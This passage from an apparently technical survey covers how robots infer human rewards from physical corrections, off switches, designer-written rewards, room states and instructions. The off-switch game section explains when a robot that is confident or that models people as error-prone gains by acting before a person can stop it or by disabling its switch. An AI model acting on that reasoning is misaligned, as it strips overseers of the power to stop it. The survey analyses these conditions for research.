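| Easy to anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Response was surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The differences in the last two rows were not significant. One participant said that after a hard push to the learning robot, "sometimes it would seem to fall into another mode".

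The tests of force, time and path quality seem to treat the 120 attempts as independent, although each person contributed twelve of them, so their p-values are probably too small. The survey analysis avoids this problem by comparing people with themselves, and it finds equally clear effects. A larger limitation is that the baseline robot cannot learn, so it was bound to need more pushing. The study therefore supports learning from pushes in general more than it supports this particular update. The task was also easy to learn because the robot only had to weigh its speed and one other feature, both of which it knew in advance.

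### Which feature did the person mean?

A push usually changes several features at once, and the rule treats all the changes as intended. In the room, the robot learned to assign reward to detours when the person only wanted to save the rug. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, describe a robot that carries coffee near a laptop and a table. The person pushes it away from the laptop, which also moves it away from the table, so it learns to avoid both, even though the person may want it to go over the table.

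Their solution is to record how uncertain each weight is. They use a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. It replaces the fixed learning rate α with a gain that depends on the current uncertainty. With a single weight that stays constant over time, the gain K and the new variance are

K = P H / (H² P + N)

P_new = (1 - K H) P

P is the current variance of the weight, N is the variance of the noise in the person's corrections, and H measures how much the feature total of the best path changes when the weight changes. If all three are 1, the first correction has a gain of 1/2 and halves the variance, and the second has a gain of 1/3. If the laptop is so far away that its weight doesn't affect the best path, H is 0 and the robot learns nothing about that weight.

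The robot can compute P_new before the person does anything, so it can choose the starting position or virtual scene that will reduce its uncertainty the most. But a push that contradicts all the earlier ones makes the robot just as confident as a push that agrees with them. Once the corrections end, the robot can plan cautiously by considering weights one standard deviation on either side of its estimate.

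Losey and O'Malley tested the filter on simulated people in 48 versions of the coffee task. These people corrected only the worst point on the path, which violated the filter's assumption about noise. The filter still learned faster than the fixed-rate rule. Choosing the scenes helped most when the robot had already learned one feature well but not the other.

Tracking uncertainty does not help if the relevant feature is missing from the robot's list. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who pushes the robot to keep a cup upright when the robot's only feature is distance from the table. With a fixed β, the robot wrongly changes the weight on distance. The paper's method instead estimates β from how well the robot's features explain the push. Here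 the estimate is low, so the robot mostly ignores the correction. This limits the wrong change to the distance weight, but the robot still does not learn to keep the cup upright.

### When people step in

All these methods assume that people intervene because the robot is doing badly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, tested this with 60 people who each supervised 64 attempts to place a shape in a hole. Without correction, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of the attempts for some participants and 75% for others. People supervising the worse robot tended to withhold needed corrections, while those supervising the better one were more prone to give unnecessary ones. Both results were the opposite of what the experimenters had predicted. A person's decision to push therefore depends on the reward function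 and also on the robot's record, which the models above leave out. The study did support the assumption about effort, since people who used more force made more precise corrections.

The timing of an intervention may also carry information. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) found that timing helped a robot guess the person's goal from the start of a push, but added little to its knowledge of the task's finer constraints.

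In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turn 876 corrections by 120 people into two sets of pairwise comparisons. For the first set, they assume that each point on the corrected path is better than the matching point on the path it replaced. This only requires the correction to be an improvement, not the best possible path. For the second, they assume that the robot's behaviour got steadily worse until the person stepped in.

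The first set was slightly better for inferring the goal. The second predicted the time until the next intervention with an average error of 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.18 seconds for the first. Wang and Fitzgerald conclude that the two sets are complementary, but a model that combined them was not significantly better at either task than the second set alone. They have not yet used the learned values to control a robot.

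### The off-switch game

Switching a robot off is a cruder intervention, and it works only if the robot leaves the switch alone. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its switch, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot that is unsure of its reward function would prefer to let a person decide whether to switch it off.

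The robot has one possible action, which is worth U to the person. The robot wants to maximise the person's payoff, but has only a probability distribution over U. It can do one of three things:

- act at once without giving the person a chance to stop it, for a payoff of U
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0
- announce the action and wait, after which the person either allows it (U) or switches the robot off (0)

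If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[π(U) U] - max{E[U], 0}

A person who never errs allows the action exactly when U is positive, so waiting is worth the average of max{U, 0}. This is never less than max{E[U], 0}, and it is greater whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Such a robot has no reason to resist, since the person will switch it off only when that is the better outcome.

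The argument holds only if the person's decision depends on U, the value of the action. If lightning switched the robot off with a fixed probability, regardless of U, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

In the room, suppose the robot plans to take the detour, which is worth 2 under the first two candidates and -1 if the goal is worthless. With a uniform prior, acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting for a perfect person is worth (2 + 2 + 0)/3 = 1.33, a gain of 0.33. A Boltzmann person with β = 1 would stop a good detour 12% of the time and allow a bad one 27% of the time. The gain then depends on β and on what the robot already knows:

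| Robot has seen | P(goal worthless) | Gain, no errors | Gain, β = 1 | Gain, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.08 | -0.15 |
| One detour | 0.19 | 0.19 | -0.05 | -0.31 |
| Three detours | 0.03 | 0.03 | -0.21 | -0.50 |

When the gain is negative, the robot expects to serve the person better by acting before they can stop it. As the robot learns from demonstrations what the person wants, it has less reason to wait.

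Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] - |μ| P(override)

P(override) is the probability that the person overrules what the robot would have done alone, and π′ is the slope of π, or how strongly the person's decision responds to U. The formula follows from a property of normal distributions, E[U π(U)] = μ E[π(U)] + σ² E[π′(U)]. As the robot becomes more certain of U, σ² shrinks and the first term, σ² E[π′(U)], vanishes. A robot that is certain of U therefore waits only for a person who never errs. For a Boltzmann chooser, π′ = β π(1 - π), so the first term also vanishes as β approaches zero and the person's choices become random. Sometimes a robot should not wait. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

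Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would strengthen its reason to wait, but in simulations the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Excess uncertainty did more harm when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The result also depends on the robot's model being right. In the table's first row, a robot that assumes β = 0.5 would bypass a person who in fact never errs. A robot whose list of candidates left out "goal worthless" would see no gain from waiting, because the detour would look good under every remaining candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

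Later papers relax some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any belief about U and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the person send costly messages and again find that the robot will leave the off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about the person's utility. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the choice between acting and asking to many steps, but the robot's reason to ask comes from rewards learned during the game rather than built-in uncertainty.

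### Learning from the switch

The original game ends when the person presses the switch, so it doesn't specify what the robot should learn from the press. Jeon and colleagues fill this gap by grounding "off" as staying put for the remaining time and "no action" as following the planned path. If rewards add up over time, the part already travelled cancels out when the two are compared.

Suppose the robot in the room is about to take S. Pressing the switch means choosing N over S:

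| Candidate reward | P(off \| r) | Posterior if switched off | Posterior if left on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the rug | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Rug does not matter | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.77 |
| Protect the rug, goal worthless | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.01 |

Switching the robot off almost rules out "rug does not matter". Unlike a push, it is also evidence about the goal, because a robot that stays put never gets there. The person could have pushed the robot onto the detour instead, so switching it off might suggest that they did not want it to reach the goal at all, but the model leaves this out. On these figures, the detour is still worth 0.33 on average, so a robot that maximises the average would take it when switched on again.

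Leaving the robot on is evidence too, but only if the person was watching and could have reached the switch in time.

The grounding can fail badly when the person presses the switch late. Suppose that the rug takes four steps to cross and that, if the rug matters, each step on it lowers the reward by 1. The person presses the switch after the first step, with ten steps of time left. In the model, "off" means that the robot stands on the rug for all ten, which would lower the reward by 10 if the rug matters. Finishing the crossing would lower it by only 3. The robot therefore assigns a probability of 0.98 to the rug not mattering. A person who switches a robot off on a rug presumably intends to pick the robot up, and the modeller would have to include that in the meaning of "off".

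## A reward function written by a designer, and a room people have lived in

People push a robot or switch it off in reaction to what it is doing at that moment. They also leave evidence of what they want before the robot starts, as when an engineer writes a reward function or the residents of a house keep it the way they like it. In both cases the robot sees only the result and has to infer which choices led to it.

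### A written reward function as evidence

A robot normally treats its reward function as the definition of its task. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat it as an observation about what the designer wants. They call the designer's function the proxy reward and infer the true reward from it.

Designers write a reward function, watch what the robot does, and adjust the function until the behaviour looks right. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is building an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid an overnight flight. At first she penalises only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stopover instead of a $7 direct flight. She adds a penalty for stopovers, the assistant picks the $7 flight, and she thinks she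 has finished. Because the assistant never wrongly picked an overnight flight during testing, she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise them, and the next time it buys a cheap overnight flight.

Alice's reward function is therefore good evidence about stopovers and none at all about overnight flights. The likelihood in inverse reward design expresses this by scoring a proxy only on the behaviour it produces in the training environment:

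P(r̃ | r) = exp(β E[r(τ)]) / Z(r)

Here r̃ is the proxy, r is a candidate for the true reward, and τ is what the robot does in the training environment when it optimises r̃. The designer is a Boltzmann chooser whose options are reward functions. If two candidates for the true reward differ only in features missing from the training environment, any given proxy is equally likely under both, so the proxy cannot be used to distinguish between them.

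Suppose a designer tests the robot in a room without a rug and chooses between two reward functions. One sends the robot straight to the goal and the other makes it stay put. She writes the first one, which gives 3 for reaching the goal, subtracts 1 for a detour and does not mention rugs. Going straight to the goal is truly worth 3 under the first two candidates and 0 if the goal is worthless, so with β = 1:

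| Candidate reward | Prior | P(r̃ \| r) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the rug | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Rug does not matter | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Protect the rug, goal worthless | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

If the robot moves to the room with the rug and takes the proxy literally, it walks straight across the rug. A robot that uses the posterior takes the detour if it maximises the average reward, and stays put if it maximises the worst-case reward. Maximising the average is enough to avoid the rug here only because two of the three candidates penalise crossing it and none rewards it. If crossing a rug were equally likely to be rewarded or penalised under the prior, the average weight on crossing would be zero, and only a cautious planner would avoid the rug.

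In inverse reward design, what the proxy leaves out depends on the training environment. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed.

### The cost of the normaliser

The normaliser Z(r) sums exp(β E[r(τ′)]) over every reward function the designer could have written, where τ′ is the behaviour each would produce. There are usually infinitely many such functions, and the robot has to solve a planning problem to find the behaviour for each. It can't skip the calculation, because Z depends on r, as does the denominator missing from the 2007 likelihood.

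Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The more direct one draws a random sample of reward functions, finds the feature totals that each produces in the training environment, and adds up only those. They found that it helped to include the candidate r itself in the sum. (Their printed formula leaves out the exponential for this extra term, presumably by mistake.)

The other approximation borrows the normaliser from maximum-entropy IRL, which sums over trajectories instead of reward functions:

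P(r̃ | r) ≈ [exp(E[r(τ)]) / Σ exp(r(τ′))]^β

This amounts to running the proxy in the training environment and treating the result as β expert demonstrations, where a larger β means more trust in the designer. In the room without a rug, the sum would also include a pointless detour, which changes the posterior only slightly, to 0.38, 0.38 and 0.23.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both approximations in Lavaland, a gridworld where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava, which the designer had not considered. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

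In the two simpler versions, the robot could identify terrain directly. One had a separate feature for lava, whose weight made no difference in training. The other modelled reward hacking, where a robot exploits a loophole in its reward function. Two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but on lava the first gave the reading for grass and the second gave the reading for the target. A robot that relied on the second sensor would head for the lava.

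In the two harder versions, the robot saw each cell only as 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The intended rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and -0.2 for grass. The simulated designer either fitted a linear function to 1000 examples of these three terrains or trained a classifier to recognise them and attached the rewards to its output.

A robot using inverse reward design with cautious planning entered lava less often than one that took the proxy reward literally. It did nearly as well with the fitted linear function as in the simpler versions. All the methods did much worse with the classifier, which could label a lava cell as the target before the robot evaluated it.

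These results depend on the planner as well as the inference. The planner took the worst case over a sample of reward functions, which requires a common zero point for comparing them. In the room with the rug, if staying put counts as zero under every candidate, the worst cases are -4 for crossing the rug, -1 for the detour and 0 for staying put, so the robot stays put. If the robot's reward in the training room counts as zero instead, the worst cases are -4, -1 and -3, so it takes the detour. Using the training behaviour as the zero point worked best in preliminary tests, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to the similarity between the training and test maps.

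A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would be good, such as a pot of gold. The method can recover the true reward only if one of its candidate rewards approximates it. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell's colour, probably no weighted sum of them would describe how the robot should treat lava.

### Designers with more than one environment

The Lavaland experiment had no human designers, but *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) tested the same likelihood on people. Participants wrote a separate reward function for each environment, which is easier than finding one that works everywhere. The method treats each of these proxy rewards as a separate choice, scored in the environment the designer wrote it for, and the robot plans with the posterior mean.

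Thirty people used sliders to set the reward weights in five gridworlds, and 60 others did the same for a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Everyone wrote both separate reward functions and a joint one. Across the two studies, writing separate functions took 51.4% less time on average, and the resulting behaviour lost 69.8% less reward in new environments. In the gridworlds, the average rating for ease of use was 5.49 for separate functions, compared with 2.35 for a joint one.

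Treating a proxy as evidence explained only part of the improvement. When Ratner and colleagues also applied inverse reward design to the joint reward functions, these improved but still did worse than the separate ones. The advantage of designing separately was clearest when each environment contained three or four of the five relevant features. It mostly disappeared when each contained all five, because the designer then had to balance everything at once. The experimenters also showed participants the correct path, so the studies measured how well people can turn a known behaviour into weights, whereas real designers may be unsure what the right behaviour is.

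Mindermann and colleagues get the missing information by asking the designer to choose between a few reward functions at a time. For example, the assistant could offer Alice two reward functions that ignore stopovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Her choice reveals what she thinks of overnight flights, even though she would buy neither ticket. Small menus also make the normaliser quick to compute, because the sum has only a few terms.

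Their method picks the menu with the highest expected information gain. They tested it on simulated designers who followed the likelihood exactly, in a flight-booking task and a 10 × 10 gridworld. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small menus led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, though large menus were better for the first question. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) later extended this approach.

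### What an untrodden rug is evidence for

A designer writes a reward function to tell the robot something, but people also leave evidence of their preferences without meaning to. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses this second kind of evidence. In its main example, a household robot enters a room with a fragile vase in the middle. Alice, who lives there, asks it to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase. The intact vase is evidence that she cares about it, because otherwise she would probably have broken it by now.

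The robot did not see what Alice did, so it considers every past that could have led to the present state s and adds up their probabilities:

P(s | r) = Σ P(τ | r), over all trajectories τ that end in s

Suppose a robot enters the room with the rug after one person has been there, and finds the rug untrodden. The person either took the detour or never moved, so the likelihood is P(L | r) + P(N | r). This is 0.96 under "protect the rug", 0.29 under "rug does not matter" and 0.99 under "goal worthless". The posterior probabilities are 0.43, 0.13 and 0.44 respectively, compared with 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 after watching the detour. The untrodden rug is slightly stronger evidence that the rug matters, but it leaves the value of the goal much less certain, because the robot doesn't know whether the person ever went there.

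The reward-rational version by Jeon and colleagues, where the person chooses the state itself, gives a different answer because it averages the rewards of the possible pasts instead of adding up their probabilities. Under "rug does not matter", the untrodden rug is worth (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and the trodden one 3:

| Candidate reward | P(untrodden), sum over pasts | Posterior | P(untrodden), choice of state | Posterior |
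|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the rug | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| Rug does not matter | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Protect the rug, goal worthless | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.97 | 0.49 |

The largest difference is in the second row. Someone who wants the goal and doesn't care about the rug takes the detour 26% of the time and stays put 4% of the time. The original formula adds these two figures. The reformulation gives the two pasts equal weight, so the unlikely one, staying put, lowers the value of an untrodden rug.

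The probabilities from the two formulas can even change in opposite directions. Suppose we add three ways to idle in the room without touching the rug, each worth 0. Under "rug does not matter", the original formula's probability of an untrodden rug rises from 0.29 to 0.36, as it should when there are more ways to leave the rug alone. In the reformulation, it falls from 0.12 to 0.07. Jeon and colleagues say the two formulas would be equivalent if choice probabilities were proportional to reward instead of its exponential, but this would also require every state to have the same number of pasts.

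The original model fits the room more naturally, because the person chose a route and the state of the rug was a by-product. Treating the state as the choice makes more sense when somebody arranged it on purpose, like the shoes lined up by the door.

### Simulating the past

Shah and colleagues call their algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It models Alice with maximum causal entropy and describes rewards as weighted sums of features. It starts with a guess at the weights and repeats three steps:

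1. Compute how Alice would behave with these weights.
2. Find how probable each possible past is, given the observed state and the current weights.
3. For each past, compute the change in weights that would make it more likely, as if it were a demonstration, and apply the average of these changes, weighted by the probabilities from step 2.

The result is a single most probable set of weights. Shah and colleagues also wrote a sampler for the whole posterior, much like the one in Bayesian IRL, but set it aside because it was slower and noisier in early tests.

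Following the inferred reward alone would usually make the robot do nothing, since the room is already as Alice seems to like it. The robot therefore adds the inferred weights to those of the task it was set:

θ_final = θ_Alice + λ θ_task

Shah and colleagues compared this with three alternatives in small gridworlds. One robot followed the task reward alone, another was penalized for changing any feature of the room, and a third was penalized for making other states harder to reach. They tuned the trade-off for each method.

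| Environment | Task reward alone | Penalty for changes | Penalty for lost options | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apple picking, no stated task | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train needs batteries, stated in task | Succeeds | If penalty is small | If penalty is small | Succeeds |
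| Train needs batteries, not stated | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's route | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The penalties work when the robot should leave things alone, but they give it no way to learn that Alice wants something to change. In the battery example, one of two batteries is gone and the train is still running. RLSP infers that Alice wants a working train, so the robot puts in the other battery. RLSP also wrongly infers that she dislikes having batteries, because that would explain the missing one equally well. With the penalty for changes, the robot instead breaks the train to stop its position from changing.

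RLSP fails in the last environment because Alice had no reason to go near the vase, so the robot can't learn anything about her wishes from finding it intact. The robot behaved better when Shah and colleagues hid her starting point from it. It avoided the vase because it now considered pasts in which she had started at the purple door and deliberately walked around the vase, although those pasts did not happen.

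The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. In the room with the rug, if Alice made five independent visits without stepping on it, the probability of "rug does not matter" would fall from 0.13 to about 0.001. In the gridworlds, overestimating the time did little harm when the robot was inferring what to avoid. It did more harm when the robot was inferring a task, because someone who wanted apples very much would have collected more than two in 100 steps. Underestimating the time left the robot unsure what Alice wanted.

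### From one room to a running cheetah

RLSP needs hand-written features, a known environment and few enough states to account for every past. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) introduces Deep RLSP, which still needs a known environment but removes the other two requirements. It learns features with a neural network and trains two more networks to simulate backwards in time. One predicts Alice's previous action, and the other predicts the state she took it in. From the observed state, the algorithm simulates a few steps back, then simulates forwards from there using the policy for the current reward. If a vase stays intact on the backward path but breaks on the forward path, the algorithm lowers the reward for breaking vases.

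Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated bodies with continuous movements. They trained an expert on the true reward and gave the algorithm a few snapshots of its behaviour. They compared Deep RLSP with a much simpler method that just rewards states for resembling the average snapshot, and with GAIL, an imitation method that also saw the expert's actions. With ten snapshots, the average returns over three runs were:

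| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | Resemble the snapshots | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pendulum | 1000 | 335 | 3 | 1000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 6917 | 6245 | -296 |
| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 7917 | 12,829 | -283 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3274 | 47 | 159 | 813 |
| Hopper, a fall costs reward | 3363 | 2998 | 3103 | 784 |

The simple method did as well as Deep RLSP or better on most of these tasks, which suggests that simulating the past added little. Each snapshot includes the speed of every joint, so a snapshot of a running cheetah already shows most of the task. Simulating the past mattered more when the cheetah had to balance on its front leg. Deep RLSP learned to do this fairly well from one snapshot, while the simple method learned nothing resembling it. Lindner and colleagues could judge the balancing only by watching videos.

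These experiments also differ from the original idea. The snapshots came from an expert in the middle of a task, whereas a robot entering a house sees what several people have left behind. Deep RLSP, like RLSP, assumes that one person produced the state. It would also have trouble with a room that is messy because its owner has been too busy to tidy it.

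## A person who speaks: instructions and comments as evidence

Someone who talks to a robot means to tell it something, whereas the people who lived in a room may never have meant to. A short sentence usually fits several courses of behaviour, though, so the robot has to work out which of them the speaker wants, partly from what the speaker could have said instead.

In reward-rational choice, an instruction stands for an equal chance of each trajectory consistent with it. Suppose the person in the room with the rug can say one of three things to the robot. The value of each instruction is the average value of its trajectories:

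| Instruction | Consistent with | Protect the rug | Rug does not matter | Goal worthless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep off the rug" | L or N | 1 | 1 | -0.5 |
| "Go to the goal" | S or L | 0.5 | 2.5 | -2.5 |
| "Stay put" | N | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 1, a person who wants to protect the rug says "keep off the rug" with probability

e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5 + e⁰) ≈ 0.51

The probability of the instruction is 0.17 if the rug does not matter and 0.36 if the goal is worthless. Starting from a uniform prior, hearing the instruction therefore gives these two hypotheses posterior probabilities of 0.16 and 0.35, and the remaining hypothesis 0.49.

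A robot that took the words literally would have no reason to prefer the detour to staying put, because both keep it off the rug. Under the posterior, the detour is worth 0.96 on average and staying put is worth 0. Jeon and colleagues make the same point with the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moved would obey it, but a person who wanted the robot to do nothing would have said so.

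This reasoning is only as reliable as the list of alternatives. Without "stay put" in the choice set, the posterior becomes 0.37, 0.11 and 0.52, and "goal worthless" is now the most probable, because "keep off the rug" has become the best available way to ask for a robot that doesn't move. Adding an instruction can have the same effect. If the person could also have said "take the long way round", which is consistent only with L, the posterior is 0.34, 0.19 and 0.47, because someone who wanted the detour could have asked for it directly. Nobody knows which sentences a real speaker considered, and a natural language has far more than four.

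The result also depends on which trajectories an instruction is grounded in. Jeon and colleagues first ground the instruction to avoid a rug in all trajectories that stay off it, but in their illustration they include only those that also reach the goal. If "keep off the rug" is grounded in L alone, the original three instructions give 0.55, 0.27 and 0.19.

### Informing a listener or getting results

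Jeon and colleagues write that their treatment of language is "in fact equivalent to the rational speech acts model", a standard account of how listeners infer more than the words literally say. In that model, a literal listener considers only what the words mean. A speaker makes a Boltzmann choice among utterances, preferring those that would make the literal listener more confident of the truth. A pragmatic listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer what the speaker had in mind.

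For example, suppose Alice says that she ate some of the cookies. This is literally true even if she ate all of them, so a literal listener gives a probability of one half to her having eaten them all and one half to her having left a few. If Alice ate them all, saying "all" would make the literal listener certain of it, so with β = 1 she would say "all" two thirds of the time and "some" one third. If she left a few, only "some" is true. The pragmatic listener therefore gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 0.75 to her having left a few.

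The speaker's formula in this model is

P(u | w) ∝ exp(β log P(w | u))

where u is the utterance, w is the true state of the world and P(w | u) is the literal listener's belief. Jeon and colleagues also have a speaker who makes a Boltzmann choice and a listener who inverts it. But their speaker values an utterance for the reward it brings, where the standard speaker values it for the information it gives.

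The two speakers can behave differently in the room. Suppose the speaker wants the robot to take the detour. "Keep off the rug" and "go to the goal" are equally informative, because each leaves the robot with two options, one of which is the detour. A speaker who cares about results prefers "keep off the rug", because a robot that wrongly stays put does less harm than one that walks over the rug.

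After "keep off the rug", this hardly changes the inference. A model in which the person picks a route by the Boltzmann formula and then picks informative words for it gives 0.47, 0.15 and 0.38, close to the figures above. The gap widens when mistakes are costly. Suppose that crossing the rug subtracts 40 when the rug matters, instead of 4, and that the person says only "go to the goal". The robot's belief is then:

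| Candidate reward | Speaker maximises reward | Speaker informs about a route |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the rug | Almost 0 | 0.31 |
| Rug does not matter | Almost 1 | 0.59 |
| Protect the rug, goal worthless | Almost 0 | 0.10 |

A reward-maximising speaker who cared about such a precious rug would almost never give an instruction that allows the robot to cross it. The first robot therefore puts the chance that the rug matters at about one in a hundred million and walks straight across, while the second takes the detour. If the person forgot to mention the rug, crossing it is a disastrous mistake, and the first robot is more confident in crossing when the rug is more valuable.

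Whether reward-rational choice is equivalent to the rational speech act framework depends on how broadly one defines the framework. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) describes speakers whose utility includes aims besides informing, such as sparing someone's feelings about a haircut. If any utility is allowed, reward-rational choice is a special case of the framework, but it is not equivalent to the usual version, where the speaker only wants to inform.

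### When a false statement works better

In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) compared the two aims in simulation. They began with a reference game, the usual test for such models, in which the speaker helps a listener pick out one correct object and all the others are worth nothing. Speakers designed to inform the listener behaved identically to speakers designed to get the listener to choose well.

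They then gave every object some value. The objects combined three colours with three shapes, and an object's value was the sum of the values of its colour and shape. The listener had to choose one of three objects. The speaker could send one message about the value of one feature, such as "green is worth 2", and the message could be false. The listener believed it either way. Sumers and colleagues tried three kinds of speaker on all 84 possible sets of three objects:

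| Speaker's aim | Messages that were true | Listener's reward in this set | Listener's reward across all sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give accurate beliefs | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Get the single best object chosen | 33% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Raise the listener's expected reward | 36% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

The third speaker is the most similar to the one in reward-rational choice. It might say that circles are worth 2 when they are worth 1, because the exaggeration gets the listener to pick the right object. The listener does well this time but has learned a false value for circles, which leads to worse choices elsewhere.

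When the third speaker had to help the listener choose from all nine objects at once, 53% of its messages were true, and the listener's reward across sets of three rose to 0.95. In the limit where this speaker makes no mistakes, it always tells the truth. So a speaker who cares only about results has some reason to be honest if the listener will use the information widely. The first speaker picked true facts at random, so its messages were often irrelevant.

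A robot risks reading an exaggeration as a sincere statement about the reward. In *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues model a speaker who aims to be both truthful and relevant, and so values the listener's beliefs as well as actions.

### Instructions for now, descriptions for later

If the speaker cares about how widely a message will apply, the form of the message is also evidence. The instruction "Take the long way round" is useful only in a room with the same layout. The comment "I don't want anyone walking on that rug" lets the robot choose the route, but it still applies after someone moves the furniture.

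Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, studied this choice in a game about picking mushrooms. A guide knows how much each feature of a mushroom is worth and can send one message to a tourist. An instruction names one of nine mushrooms, and a tourist who doesn't find it in a patch picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is worth -2". The guide's utility depends on how many patches the tourist will visit, which they call the horizon, H:

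U = (1/H) × reward in the patch the guide can see + (1 - 1/H) × average reward in unknown patches

At a horizon of H = 1, only the visible patch counts, and an instruction most reliably gets the best mushroom picked. As H grows, descriptions work better. In one simulated patch, as the horizon lengthened, the guide went from singling out the spotted red mushroom to warning against blue, and then to describing green, even though the visible patch had no green mushrooms.

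A listener who knows H can invert this model to infer the feature values. A listener who doesn't can infer both together:

P(w | u) ∝ Σ P(u | w, H) P(H) P(w)

Here w is the list of feature values, and the sum runs over the possible horizons. An instruction suggests that the guide was thinking only of this patch, so the listener draws narrower conclusions from it than from a description, which suggests a longer horizon.

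Sumers and colleagues tested the model on 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists by choosing messages from drop-down menus. The tourists were about to visit one, two or four patches. All but three participants used both instructions and descriptions, and they favoured instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting two or four.

How useful the messages were depended on the listener. A literal listener earned an average of 0.79 in new patches. Two pragmatic listeners that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91, one that knew the true horizon earned 0.93, and one that inferred it earned 0.94. Sumers and colleagues explain that inferring the horizon did better than knowing it because participants did not follow the theory perfectly, so the horizon that best explained a message was not always the true one. I would not read much into a difference of 0.01,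 however.

The significance test for this result treats the 2772 messages as independent, although only 99 people chose them. The experimenters also set β to the value that worked best for these two listeners.

In theory, a guide who cares only about the tourist's reward should exaggerate, for instance by saying spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1. Participants also departed from this prediction, regularly choosing the true description even when the false one would have earned the tourist more. At least in this game, people wanted to inform as well as to get results, which counts against modelling the speaker as maximising reward alone. A robot can learn more from a speaker who doesn't exaggerate.

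### The flight and the words used for it

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) observe in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* that one sentence can both request an action and give evidence about the speaker's preferences. For example, a customer might say "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight is also the most expensive. Naming the airline rather than the price suggests that the customer chose the flight for its airline, whereas a booking assistant that considered only the choice of flight might infer a preference for expensive flights.

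Their speaker is a mixture:

P(u | r) = α P_action(u | r) + (1 - α) P_reward(u | r)

In the first part, the customer chooses the best flight available and picks words that would lead a listener to it. In the second, the customer describes their preferences without regard to the flights on offer. The constant α sets the balance between the two parts, and Lin and colleagues fix it at 0.5. Two networks built on BERT, a small language model, supply the probabilities. One estimates which flight a sentence refers to, and the other estimates which sentence would describe a given set of preferences.

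The data for "Inferring Rewards from Language in Context" came from a flight-booking game played by pairs of online workers. One player, the customer, received random weights on eight features, such as price, number of stops and airline. The customer typed requests to the other player, the assistant, who had to book the right flight from three options. Both earned more if the assistant could soon choose without help, so customers had a reason to explain their preferences. The 813 games produced 2568 utterances.

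The test was whether the inferred weights picked out the best of three flights in new, randomly generated sets, where guessing would succeed a third of the time:

| Model | Best flight chosen |
|---|---|
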